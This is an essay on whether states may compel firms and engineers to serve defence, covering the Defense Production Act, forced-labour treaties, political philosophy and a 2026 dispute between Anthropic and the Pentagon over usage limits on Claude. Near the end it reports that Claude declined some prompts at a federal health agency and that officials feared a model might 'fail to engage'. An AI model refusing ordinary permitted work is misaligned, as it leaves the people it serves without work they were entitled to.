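# Compelling Companies and Engineers to Serve National Survival

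## What it means to compel a company or an engineer

Many states keep laws that let them order private businesses, and sometimes individuals, to work for the nation's defence. In March 2020, when American hospitals feared running out of ventilators, President Donald Trump used one of these laws, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, to make General Motors accept ventilator contracts and put them ahead of its other work. In Britain, a wartime regulation of 1940 let the Minister of Labour direct anyone in the country to any job he thought they could do. He could order an engineer by letter to work at an aircraft factory, and she could go to prison if she ignored the order.

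The moral question is whether a government may compel a company or a person to serve when it believes that survival depends on it. "Existential threat" can mean a danger to the survival of a nation as a self-governing society or to the survival of humanity. For most countries, a pandemic that fills the hospitals is neither. The moral question arose over nuclear weapons in the 1940s and has come back with artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against the AI company Anthropic.

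### A scale of compulsion

Compulsion is a legal order backed by penalties. Payment, persuasion and the loss of a contract do not count. Governments can do a lot without compulsion, even under a law designed for it. In June 2026, Trump invoked the Defense Production Act because the war with Iran had raised fears about munitions stocks, but the section he chose only lets the government and private firms make "voluntary agreements" (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). The distinction is less clear when companies enter voluntary talks knowing that an order is possible. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) cites James Baker, a former military judge, for the point that a power can provide enough leverage without being invoked.

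The least demanding order requires a company only to provide information. President Joe Biden used the DPA to make AI developers report on how they trained their systems, on the results of tests in which people deliberately attacked them, and on their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Trump has since rescinded that order. A priority order goes further by requiring a company to fill the government's orders for its existing products before those of other customers. Rozenshtein describes this as the everyday use of the DPA, in defence procurement and even for software. A compelled contract removes the company's choice of whether to do the work. The General Motors order was formally a compelled contract, though the company had already begun preparing to build ventilators with a medical manufacturer.

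The state can also demand a different product. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones, relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural statute that fills gaps in the law. In one of the cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that Congress had chosen not to confer such a power. Rozenshtein argues that an order under the DPA to retrain an AI model to remove its safety restrictions would be a similar demand on firmer legal ground, because the DPA expressly grants a power to compel. He thinks courts might still balk.

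Requisition takes property, or the use of it, normally with compensation. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, a section separate from the DPA, provides for "Government possession" when a firm fails to give precedence to a defence order. Nationalisation transfers the company itself to the state. Britain nationalised the aircraft maker Short Brothers in 1943.

While all of these orders apply to firms, direction of labour applies to people. It is a legal power to assign civilians to particular jobs or keep them there, like the power the British minister held. It differs from conscription, which is compulsory enrolment in the armed forces. The last kind of order is an order to stop, which for advanced AI has so far mostly been only proposed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes growing support in both American parties for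 ideas ranging from mandatory kill switches, which would let someone shut a system down, to bans on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

These measures do not rank neatly from mild to severe, because how severe each one seems depends largely on whether one considers financial loss or conscience. Engineers at a nationalised company can still resign, while direction of labour can keep an engineer in her job without affecting the shareholders. An order to stop may ruin a business, but it does not force anyone to build something they find abhorrent.

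### Threats from a rival and threats from the technology

The danger a government has in mind also matters. An enemy might gain the technology first and use it to conquer or destroy, or the technology might do catastrophic harm whoever builds it. People have had both fears about nuclear weapons. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were afraid that Germany would build one first. Later, people came to fear that the arsenals would lead to a war that nobody survived, whichever side started it.

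These two threats can call for opposite orders. A government that fears a rival will want the company to accept the military contract, speed up, and perhaps remove restrictions that hinder the army, and it will want the engineers to stay. If it fears the technology, it will want the same company to slow down or shut the project, and it may be glad to see the engineers stop work. Each order can also make the other danger worse, because hurrying leaves a laboratory less time for safety testing, while halting gives the rival time to catch up unless the rival halts too. Reporting most plainly serves both purposes, because the government needs the facts whichever way it decides.

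Within a single year, American officials have looked to the DPA both to force companies to build and to force them to stop. In February 2026, Hegseth wanted to use it to get an AI model on the military's terms. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in September Trump said the same Act and existing national security laws already let the government rein in threats from AI, while experts warned that nobody had tested such tools against the most advanced models. A government that appeals to national survival therefore needs to say which danger it means, because a good case for forcing a company to build does not justify forcing it to stop, or the reverse.

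### How the Defense Production Act works

The core of the DPA is a sentence in section 4511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*, that gives the president two powers. First, he may require that contracts he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" take priority over all others and, to secure that priority, may make "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" accept them and carry them out. Second, he may allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he thinks the national defence requires.

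The Act permits compulsion for much less than an existential threat. The president need not find that the nation faces destruction, or even that it is at war, and agencies must write their rules for "both emergency and nonemergency conditions". Anyone who defends a particular order by pointing to the nation's survival is making a moral argument, since the order can be lawful without that justification.

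Congress has limited this power. During the Korean War the Act covered even the slaughter of livestock, but in 1953 Congress dropped the provisions on meat and cut back control of civilian markets. Today the president may use section 4511 to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". Trump made those findings for ventilators and protective equipment on 18 March 2020, in the order that gave his health secretary the power over medical supplies.

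It is less clear whether the president can make a firm produce something it does not sell. According to Rozenshtein, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that he can. Baker replies that Congress should have said so plainly if it meant to grant that power, and the Commerce Department's own regulation lets companies, by default, reject orders for an item they do not supply. There is also little past practice to go on, because the government barely used the allocation power between the Korean War, when it rationed aluminium and copper, and the pandemic, when it redirected medical supplies.

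The reporting power comes from a separate part of the Act, Title VII, which lets the government gather information from industry and was the basis of Biden's AI order. Under section 4513, a person who wilfully disobeys a priority or allocation order risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. Rozenshtein thinks a firm in this position would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days.

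For engineers, the most important limit on the priority power is that it covers contracts and orders "(other than contracts of employment)", an exclusion the U.S. Code repeats in the Act's provision on energy supplies. The president can therefore make a company take on a job, but he cannot use this power to make anybody work for the company or stay there. Managers will still assign the work and may dismiss staff who refuse it. However, dismissal is not a legal penalty, and staff are free to resign. If enough of them did, the company might no longer be "capable" of performing the contract. In a field where few people have the skills, this gives employees considerable power over whether the order can be carried out.

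The exclusion applies to the priority power but not to the allocation power, which since 1991 has covered "services" as well as materials and facilities. A government lawyer could argue that allocating services means allocating the people who perform them. That argument seems to rest too much on one word, and courts, as Rozenshtein notes, are sceptical of agencies that claim vast authority from ambiguous text. The safer reading is that the DPA lets the government compel firms but not draft their staff. The United States would need a different law to direct engineers, and the Supreme Court's rulings on the military draft would bear on whether Congress could pass one.

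The Act is also temporary. Congress has renewed it many times, and in February 2026 it was due to lapse that September. Phillips reported that by 18 September the date had moved to December. No law extending it further appears to have passed by the end of November. Congress would have to pass any extension in a crowded month. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists government funding and several other major authorisations that all expire around 11 December, and CBS News, in *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, reported that lawmakers returned from their Thanksgiving recess without an agreed plan even for the funding. If the Act lapsed, a 1975 law would preserve the president's powers over energy supplies, and the separate statute on government possession of factories would be unaffected.

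### Forced labour in international law

International law addresses the engineer directly. The International Labour Organization's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930), the source of the standard definition, defines forced or compulsory labour as any work or service "exacted from any person under the menace of any penalty" which that person has not volunteered to do. An order to join a weapons laboratory or go to prison fits this definition.

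Article 2 of the convention excludes five kinds of work from the definition. Three are convict labour under public supervision, minor communal services, and the normal civic obligations of a self-governing country. The two that matter most for national defence are work "of a purely military character" under conscription laws and work in an emergency. Emergencies include war, fires, floods, famines, earthquakes, plagues of insects, and anything else that endangers "the existence or the well-being" of all or some of the people. It is hard to think of a real existential threat, to a nation or to humanity, that those words would not cover.

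Two later treaties follow the same pattern. Article 8 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as reproduced in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Freedom from slavery and forced labour*, exempts military service and any service exacted in an emergency or calamity "threatening the life or well-being of the community". Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights has almost the same list of exemptions. Both also exempt the civilian service that some countries require of conscientious objectors instead of military service. Both refer to service "of a military character", without the word "purely" found in the 1930 text. A government that put software engineers in uniform and then set them to work at a private AI company would find that harder to justify under the 1930 wording, unless it invoked the emergency exception.

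The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) explains that these exceptions do not "limit" the right but "delimit" it. Emergency service therefore falls outside the definition of forced labour rather than being a justified form of it. The 1930 convention included protections such as pay at the going rate, a cap of sixty days a year and a duty to look for volunteers first, but these never covered emergency work. They applied to forced labour that states could still use during a transitional period, and the International Labour Organization regards them as no longer applicable.

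Both the Covenant and the European Convention also let a state suspend some rights, including the ban on forced labour, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. Under the Covenant, the state must officially proclaim the emergency and may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. No emergency permits slavery or servitude. The European Court of Human Rights treats servitude as an aggravated form of forced labour and looks above all at whether the victims feel that their condition is permanent. Most directed workers would be far from servitude, but an order with no end date comes closer to it than one that lapses after a year.

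The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) also recognises a positive right that weighs against compulsion, which is everyone's right to the chance to earn a living by work they freely choose or accept. It allows states to limit that right by law, but only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society and only in ways compatible with the nature of the right.

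*Iversen v. Norway* (1963) suggests that an emergency may not have to be very grave to justify compelling someone to work. The Norwegian government had ordered a dentist to work for a year in an isolated village in the north. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time screened complaints before they could reach the Court, rejected his case by a majority as manifestly ill-founded. Some members thought that the work was not forced labour, while others thought that it fell under the emergency exception. If a shortage of dentists can count as an emergency, the wording of these treaties will do little to stop a government that fears for the nation's existence from compelling engineers to work.

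## The argument that defending democracy requires extraordinary burdens

A treaty that lets a government compel work in an emergency does not explain why anyone owes that work. One common explanation is that people who value democracy and live under its protection must help to defend it, even at great cost to themselves. The existential threat in this argument is usually a danger to the nation as a self-governing society, most often from a rival's use of a technology. The argument has five premises:

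1. Democracy is of great value to the people who live under it.
2. Its survival is a good that they all share and that none of them can buy alone.
3. Those who value democracy, or benefit from it, owe a share of its defence.
4. When the survival of a self-governing nation is at stake, that share can be very large.
5. Some shares can come only from the people who have a rare skill or the companies that own a rare plant.

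If all this is true, those people and companies have a duty to give extraordinary service in an emergency. A defender of compulsion must also show that the state may enforce that duty, because people have many duties, such as gratitude to their parents, that no decent state would enforce with fines and prison.

An air defence system protects every house in a city, including those whose owners paid nothing towards it. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published 1971) describes two reasons people withhold contributions to shared goods like this. Selfish people shirk because they will enjoy the good anyway. People with a sense of justice may also hold back if they suspect that others are not contributing. A technology company could reasonably suspect this of its competitors, because any firm that lends its best engineers to the army for two years may lose its market to one that lends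 none. An order that binds every firm removes this fear. This is probably the best argument for legal compulsion, since it holds even if every executive is patriotic.

### From valuing democracy to owing it something

Valuing something does not by itself create a duty to serve it, so a duty to defend democracy must come from something else. A Canadian may admire American democracy without owing it a year's work, while an American who despises it still has to pay taxes. Someone who praises democracy and won't give up anything for it may be a hypocrite, but that is not grounds for prosecuting them.

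John Stuart Mill based the duty to defend society on the protection it provides. *On Liberty* (1859) is famous for the principle that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others, but in its first chapter Mill also wrote that society may rightly compel people to give evidence in court and to bear a fair share in the common defence. In the fourth chapter he explained that everyone who receives society's protection owes a return for it. Each person must take on some of the labour and sacrifice of defending society, and society may enforce this against anyone who tries to escape it. Mill did not specify how large each person's share should be, only that some equitable principle should fix it.

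Rawls argued that people have a natural duty of justice whether or not they have benefited from institutions or promised to support them, just as they have a duty not to be cruel. They must support and comply with the just institutions that exist and apply to them, and help to create just institutions where there are none. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from a fair starting point, without knowing their own place in it. He argued that they would choose this duty over one that fell only on those who had accepted the benefits. Under the narrower duty, citizens would always wonder which of their neighbours had accepted, and the state might have to rely more on force.

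The natural duty of justice gives an engineer in a reasonably just democracy a strong reason to obey a lawful order. It is less useful to a legislature deciding whether to allow such orders, because the duty is to do one's part in a just scheme, and people disagree about whether a just scheme can include forced work at a weapons laboratory. Rawls accepted even military conscription only where the defence of liberty demanded it.

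The engineer may also have a natural duty that weighs against doing the work. Rawls included a duty not to injure people, and he found it plausible that duties not to do harm outweigh duties to do good, at least where the difference between them is clear. He admitted that he had no general rule for settling such conflicts. A defender of compulsion can reply that refusing to build a defence also leaves people exposed to harm. That is true, but the enemy would inflict that harm, whereas an engineer who builds a weapon helps cause whatever harm it does. Many who refuse this work care a great deal about that difference.

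### Fair play and benefits that nobody chose

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested another basis for the duty, now called the principle of fair play, in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, he argued, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same restraint from everyone who has benefited. Villagers who take turns on the night watch, for example, can fairly complain about a neighbour who is protected by the watch but never takes a turn.

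A recent version of the complaint appears in *The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alexander Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs. The book argues that Silicon Valley's "engineering elite" has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defence. In an extract that Semafor published, Karp and Zamiska complain that many young engineers enjoy the protection of the American security umbrella "but are responsible for none of its costs". Taken literally, this is false, since engineers' taxes help fund the armed forces. Karp and Zamiska presumably mean the danger and years of work that soldiers and weapons designers take on.

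Most engineers never asked for the protection they receive. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling amusing stories. One man has enjoyed listening from his window, and now it is his turn. Nozick thought he was plainly free to refuse, because people cannot put someone in their debt by giving him benefits he did not request.

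Rawls largely agreed. In his version, fair play binds only people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just arrangement or used the opportunities it offers. He found it hard to say what voluntary acceptance could mean for a political system that people enter at birth, and he concluded that there is "no political obligation, strictly speaking, for citizens generally". Only the natural duty binds them. But he thought fair play does bind people who hold public office and those who have used a better position in society to advance their own aims. He called this "another sense of *noblesse oblige*". On this view, a founder who made a fortune with the help of federal research money, the patent courts and American investors has an obligation of fair play, but the junior programmer who works for him may not.

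The political theorist George Klosko tried to extend the principle of fair play to everyone in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992). He argued that some goods are so necessary to an acceptable life that we can presume everybody wants them. People then need not have chosen to accept these goods, as long as the benefits outweigh the burdens and the burdens are shared fairly. Protection from invasion passes this test if anything does, but music from a loudspeaker does not. His argument seems right about defence in general, but it is weaker for any particular weapon. An engineer can agree that her country needs an army but sincerely deny that it needs the system the government wants her to build.

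In April 2026, Palantir posted on X a 22-point summary of Karp and Zamiska's book, titled *The Technological Republic, in brief*. Its first point is that Silicon Valley owes "a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible". The history partly supports this. According to Karp and Zamiska, all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County for a time after the Second World War. Fang's *Silicon Valley Goes To War* reports that Stanford University's income from government contracts and grants rose from less than $2 million in 1951 to $8.3 million in 1960. But the government was buying missiles and research with much of this money, and it received them, so to that extent the industry has already repaid the debt. Even someone who accepts the debt may ask why she must repay it in work.

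Brown (2026), writing from a libertarian position in *This Big Tech Firm Wants To Reinstate the Draft*, finds it "weird" to suggest that technology companies owe Americans anything more than the goods and services people pay for. Taken strictly, that would excuse a company from helping to fund the army that protects its offices, which is further than many libertarians would go. Still, tax is the ordinary way to pay for defence, and Palantir's own tax record makes it awkward for the company to say what others owe the country. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir wants to bring back the draft*, reports that it had $1.5 billion of American income in 2025 and paid no federal income tax, because a new law let it deduct its research expenses. A supporter of compulsion can answer that in an emergency there may be no time to turn tax revenue into skills and factories. Fair play then gives a reason to ask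 for work, but only where money is not enough.

### How much a person can owe

Rawls says people must help to create just institutions only when they can do so "without too much cost" to themselves. This limit on the natural duty does not cover institutions that already exist. Towards those, he says, everyone must do what the scheme requires, and he states no limit on the burden. An engineer would therefore be misreading Rawls if she thought the limit protected her from extraordinary demands, and so would a government that claimed an emergency suspended it.

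The limit does matter when the technology itself endangers humanity. Much of the work of preventing that harm would be building institutions that do not yet exist, such as an international body with the power to inspect AI laboratories. Rawls's duty to help build them stops where the burden becomes too great. It is odd that a threat to everyone should create a weaker duty than a threat to one democracy, and Rawls may have drawn the line with ordinary politics in mind.

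There are also limits on what an existing state can ask. Rawls treats heroism and self-sacrifice as good acts that nobody has a duty to perform, because of the loss or risk to the person performing them. A legal duty shared by thousands of people differs from one person's heroism, since each can count on the others to do their part. But the difference becomes harder to see as fewer people bear the duty and each person's share grows.

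Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, accepted no such limit. He ended *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), a study of how democracies governed in emergencies, by claiming that "no sacrifice is too great for our democracy". He added that this was especially true of the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself. Rossiter was writing mainly about suspending normal constitutional government, and his claim makes some sense there, because a nation that gives up its usual procedures for a year can get them back. But the claim is much too loose as a rule about what individuals owe. It would justify a lifetime of directed work as easily as six months, so a government would still need some way to decide how much of a burden is fair.

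American courts have compared wartime burdens on business to the military draft. In 1942, in a dispute over Bethlehem Steel's profits from the First World War, the Supreme Court reasoned that if Congress can draft men for battle, it must have at least as much power to draft the businesses that support them. The Court relied on that decision in *Lichter v. United States* (1948), which concerned the Renegotiation Act, a wartime law that let officials recover "excessive profits" from military suppliers. Jacob and Jennie Lichter ran a construction business in Cincinnati and had signed nine subcontracts in 1942, worth about $710,000. The Under Secretary of War decided that $70,000 of their profit was excessive, and after a tax credit they owed about $27,000. Four of their contracts were older than the Act. Another company in the case combed wool for private customers and did not know which of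 it would go into military goods.

The Court ruled against all of them. It reasoned that since Congress could conscript men and requisition property in wartime, it could also take back excessive profits. The Court added that in a total war, civilians should give up property and profits with at least the fortitude of a drafted soldier, who gives up comfort and security and may lose his life.

This is a strong answer to a company that complains about money, since a nation that sends conscripts to die can hardly promise its suppliers their full margin. But the argument depends on the draft being just, and anyone who rejects conscription can reply that the state may take neither lives nor profits. It also has little bearing on forced work, because the Lichters had agreed to their contracts and lost only part of the proceeds. The Court defended the recovery of profits partly as a lighter alternative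 to organising the whole economy "on the totalitarian model".

### A state that demands what it exists to protect

Thomas Hobbes thought that people set up a state to protect their lives, so it is strange that they should have to risk their lives for it. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) often lets them refuse to fight. A man may refuse if he sends a capable soldier in his place, and timid people who avoid a battle act dishonourably but not unjustly. The sovereign may still put a man to death for refusing, even when the refusal was not unjust. People may not refuse when doing so "frustrates the End" for which they created the state. If the defence of the commonwealth needs the help of everyone able to bear arms, and needs it at once, everyone is obliged to help, because otherwise creating the commonwealth was pointless.

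Hobbes was writing about soldiers, but his test of whether a refusal to serve would frustrate the country's defense extends easily to engineers. One engineer's refusal might do so if only five people in the country could do the work, but not if a hundred others could. The test therefore supports large demands only in a real emergency.

Hobbes's argument applies to any state that protects its subjects, so a dictator could use it as well as an elected president. Hobbes denied that a citizen of the republic of Lucca had any more immunity from public service than a subject in Constantinople, and he thought that freedom was the same under a monarchy as under a popular government. A specifically democratic argument needs a further condition, such as Rawls's requirement that the institutions be reasonably just.

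In *The Obligation to Die for the State* (1970), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a theory like Hobbes's cannot explain why anyone should die for their country. If people obey the state so that it will keep them alive, they no longer have a reason to obey when obedience means death. Walzer saw a better explanation in Rousseau, who held that citizens share a common life worth more to them than bare survival. But this explanation covers only people who really belong to such a community, and many citizens of a large modern state may not.

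Engineers ordered to write software seldom have to risk their lives, so most can make only a milder version of this objection. A democracy exists partly to protect people's freedom to choose their work, and the order would take that freedom away in order to defend it. The best reply is that the loss of freedom can be temporary. A year of directed work takes far less freedom from an engineer than a lifetime under a conqueror would, and unlike a soldier who dies, she will enjoy the freedom she helped to save. This reply seems convincing as long as the order has an end date and the danger of conquest is real. It is less convincing to an engineer who thinks the work is immoral, because any weapon she helped build will still exist after her year is over.

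### Why the burden may fall on a few people

The argument places a much heavier burden on people with rare abilities, although a fair share is usually understood as an equal one. The usual defence is an analogy with rescue. If a child is drowning and only one person on the beach can swim, that person has a duty to help, even though she is not at fault. Rawls includes mutual aid among the natural duties, but only where the helper can act without "excessive risk or loss". Several years of work in a secret laboratory would meet that condition less easily than a few minutes of swimming in calm water.

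The swimmer's duty also ends with the rescue. A government that keeps finding new emergencies could call on the same few hundred specialists repeatedly, while people with ordinary skills carried on with their lives. This could discourage students from learning the skills the government most needs. Defenders of compulsion can meet part of this objection by paying the specialists well, limiting their service to a fixed term and raising taxes on everyone else to spread the burden. Mill's demand for an equitable principle seems to require at least that much. But pay does little for an engineer who objects to the purpose of the work, and nobody else can take on that part of the burden for her.

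### From a duty to a draft

Karp and Zamiska present the engineers' obligation as one the industry should recognise for itself. They want software companies to "rebuild" their relationship with government and turn their attention to the country's most pressing problems, but they propose no penalty in their preface for those who decline. The first of Palantir's 22 points is the same kind of appeal.

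Palantir's sixth point, which would need legal force, is that "national service should be a universal duty" and that society should "seriously consider" moving away from an all-volunteer military. The argument rests on equal sacrifice, not on an existential threat. Palantir wants the country to fight its next war only if everyone shares the risk and the cost, which might also make voters slower to start one. Brown reads the "moral debt" as a suggestion that technology companies must do the state's bidding, and she connects it with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Her suspicion is understandable, but the text does not go that far, since none of the 22 points calls for the government to assign engineers to weapons projects or make companies accept contracts.

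A return to the draft would be a large change. The United States issued its last draft call on 7 December 1972, according to Gioino. The government is due to begin registering eligible men automatically on 18 December 2026, but registration alone does not draft anyone.

Palantir would gain if the United States spent more on military software. More than half of its revenue comes from government sales, and it holds a $10 billion contract with the US Army. Fang allows that Silicon Valley's patriotism may be genuine but still calls it "self-serving." Self-interest does not make the argument wrong, but Fang also observes, more damagingly, that American companies have profited from surveillance much like the kind they condemn in China, and that Palantir builds tools for the mass deportation of undocumented immigrants. A duty to defend democracy cannot justify a system that weakens it at home.

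Fang also reports that venture capital investment in American defence start-ups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, to around $3 billion. If companies are volunteering at that rate, a government will find it harder to show that it has to compel them. Karp and Zamiska write that Silicon Valley's rise would have been impossible without the Western tradition of protecting individual rights against the state. If so, engineers owe their gratitude partly to the freedom to refuse the government, which is another reason for caution about compelling them.

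## The argument that elected governments, not companies, must decide

The duty to bear extraordinary burdens depends on an emergency, but another argument for making companies comply, based on authority, would also hold in peacetime. In a democracy, voters choose the people who decide how the armed forces fight, and can remove them at an election. Voters have no such control over the chief executive of a technology company, so if he can decide what the army may do with a tool it relies on, he holds public power without being accountable for it.

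This argument does not depend on the country facing an existential threat. Evidence that officials have exaggerated a danger would weaken the argument from survival, but not this one.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument became a practical dispute in 2026. American intelligence and defence agencies had begun using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and even allowed offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human oversight. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

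That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the DPA to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.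 In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement statutes.

The government seems never to have carried out its threat to use the DPA. No order against Anthropic under the Act has become public, and the company's lawsuits concern its exclusion from government work. The two threats were also hard to reconcile. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, said that using the DPA would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security "rather than a threat to it".

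### Why two courts reached different results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute applied only if there was a risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so. The government had set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by trying to make a public example of a critic, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

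On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review, the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its public advocacy.

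Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, she wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

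The two cases were decided under different statutes, so both rulings can stand, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since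 2018. The court does not appear to have decided whether to rehear the case by the end of November.

### Dropping a contract term and retraining a model

Hegseth's threat to use the DPA could have meant that the government wanted the same Claude without the two contractual limits, or that it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model so that it would no longer refuse certain tasks. The California order describes the threat as the first, but in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, a senior defence official described something closer to the second, making the company adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs.

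If the government only wants the contract terms removed, it can argue that it is asking for an existing product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. Anthropic can reply that it sells no such product to anybody, since the limits are part of the service. Rozenshtein thinks both positions are arguable but that the DPA's broad allocation power favors the government. An order to retrain the model looks more like an order for a new product. The government's best textual argument for that order is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology. Such an order might also compel speech if courts treat choices about how a model should respond as editorial choices, a question Rozenshtein considers unsettled.

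The moral difference is easier to see. If the government strikes out a term, Anthropic loses control over how others use its product, but its engineers do not have to do anything. A retraining order would require them to spend weeks or months giving the model an ability they think it should not have. Someone who believes a seller should not control a product after selling it could support the first order and still oppose the second.

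The distinction also helps explain the court rulings. Lin found that the two limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The D.C. Circuit majority looked at Claude's training, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the national security version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

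Government lawyers referred repeatedly to a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, where Claude had declined some prompts. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that a military system would fail in combat, though an army still has good reason to want to know in advance what its software will refuse to do.

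### The case for leaving the decision to government

Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes the democratic argument most bluntly. In *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he insists that these decisions are "in the hands of the people". He says that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond what the law and elected leaders require when choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy". He fears "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy", and thinks a company should follow the government's foreign policy whoever is in the White House.

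Luckey also makes a practical objection in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic*. If every supplier wrote its own limits, he argues, commanders would have to check each operation against a "patchwork" of company rules. This seems right, since officers planning a strike at short notice should not have to compare several companies' terms of service. But the Pentagon could solve the problem by writing a standard contract and refusing to buy from anyone who rejects it.

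Hegseth gave similar reasons. He told Amodei that he would not let a company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions or object to individual uses. He also raised a claim, which Amodei denied, that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In April, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made the argument in constitutional terms. He wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company", in a post that appears in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

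Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He asked who is in his supply chain "besides weapons developers". A product his suppliers cannot use for their work is of little use to him. But the restrictions he described are much wider than the two in the court record, and an unsuitable product is not usually a security risk.

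OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Anthropic's talks collapsed, and it says its contract accounts for the same safeguards that Anthropic wanted. Luckey himself thinks somebody could probably have obtained "something equivalent" to Anthropic's policies by discussing them in the right way. If so, the objection cannot be that every limit a private company negotiates is undemocratic. It may matter more who appears to make the final decision or, as Luckey also suggests, how well the negotiators got along.

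### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei accepted much of the democratic argument. In his statement of 26 February he agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He claimed that a company may decline to provide a product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong, while the government remains free to buy elsewhere.

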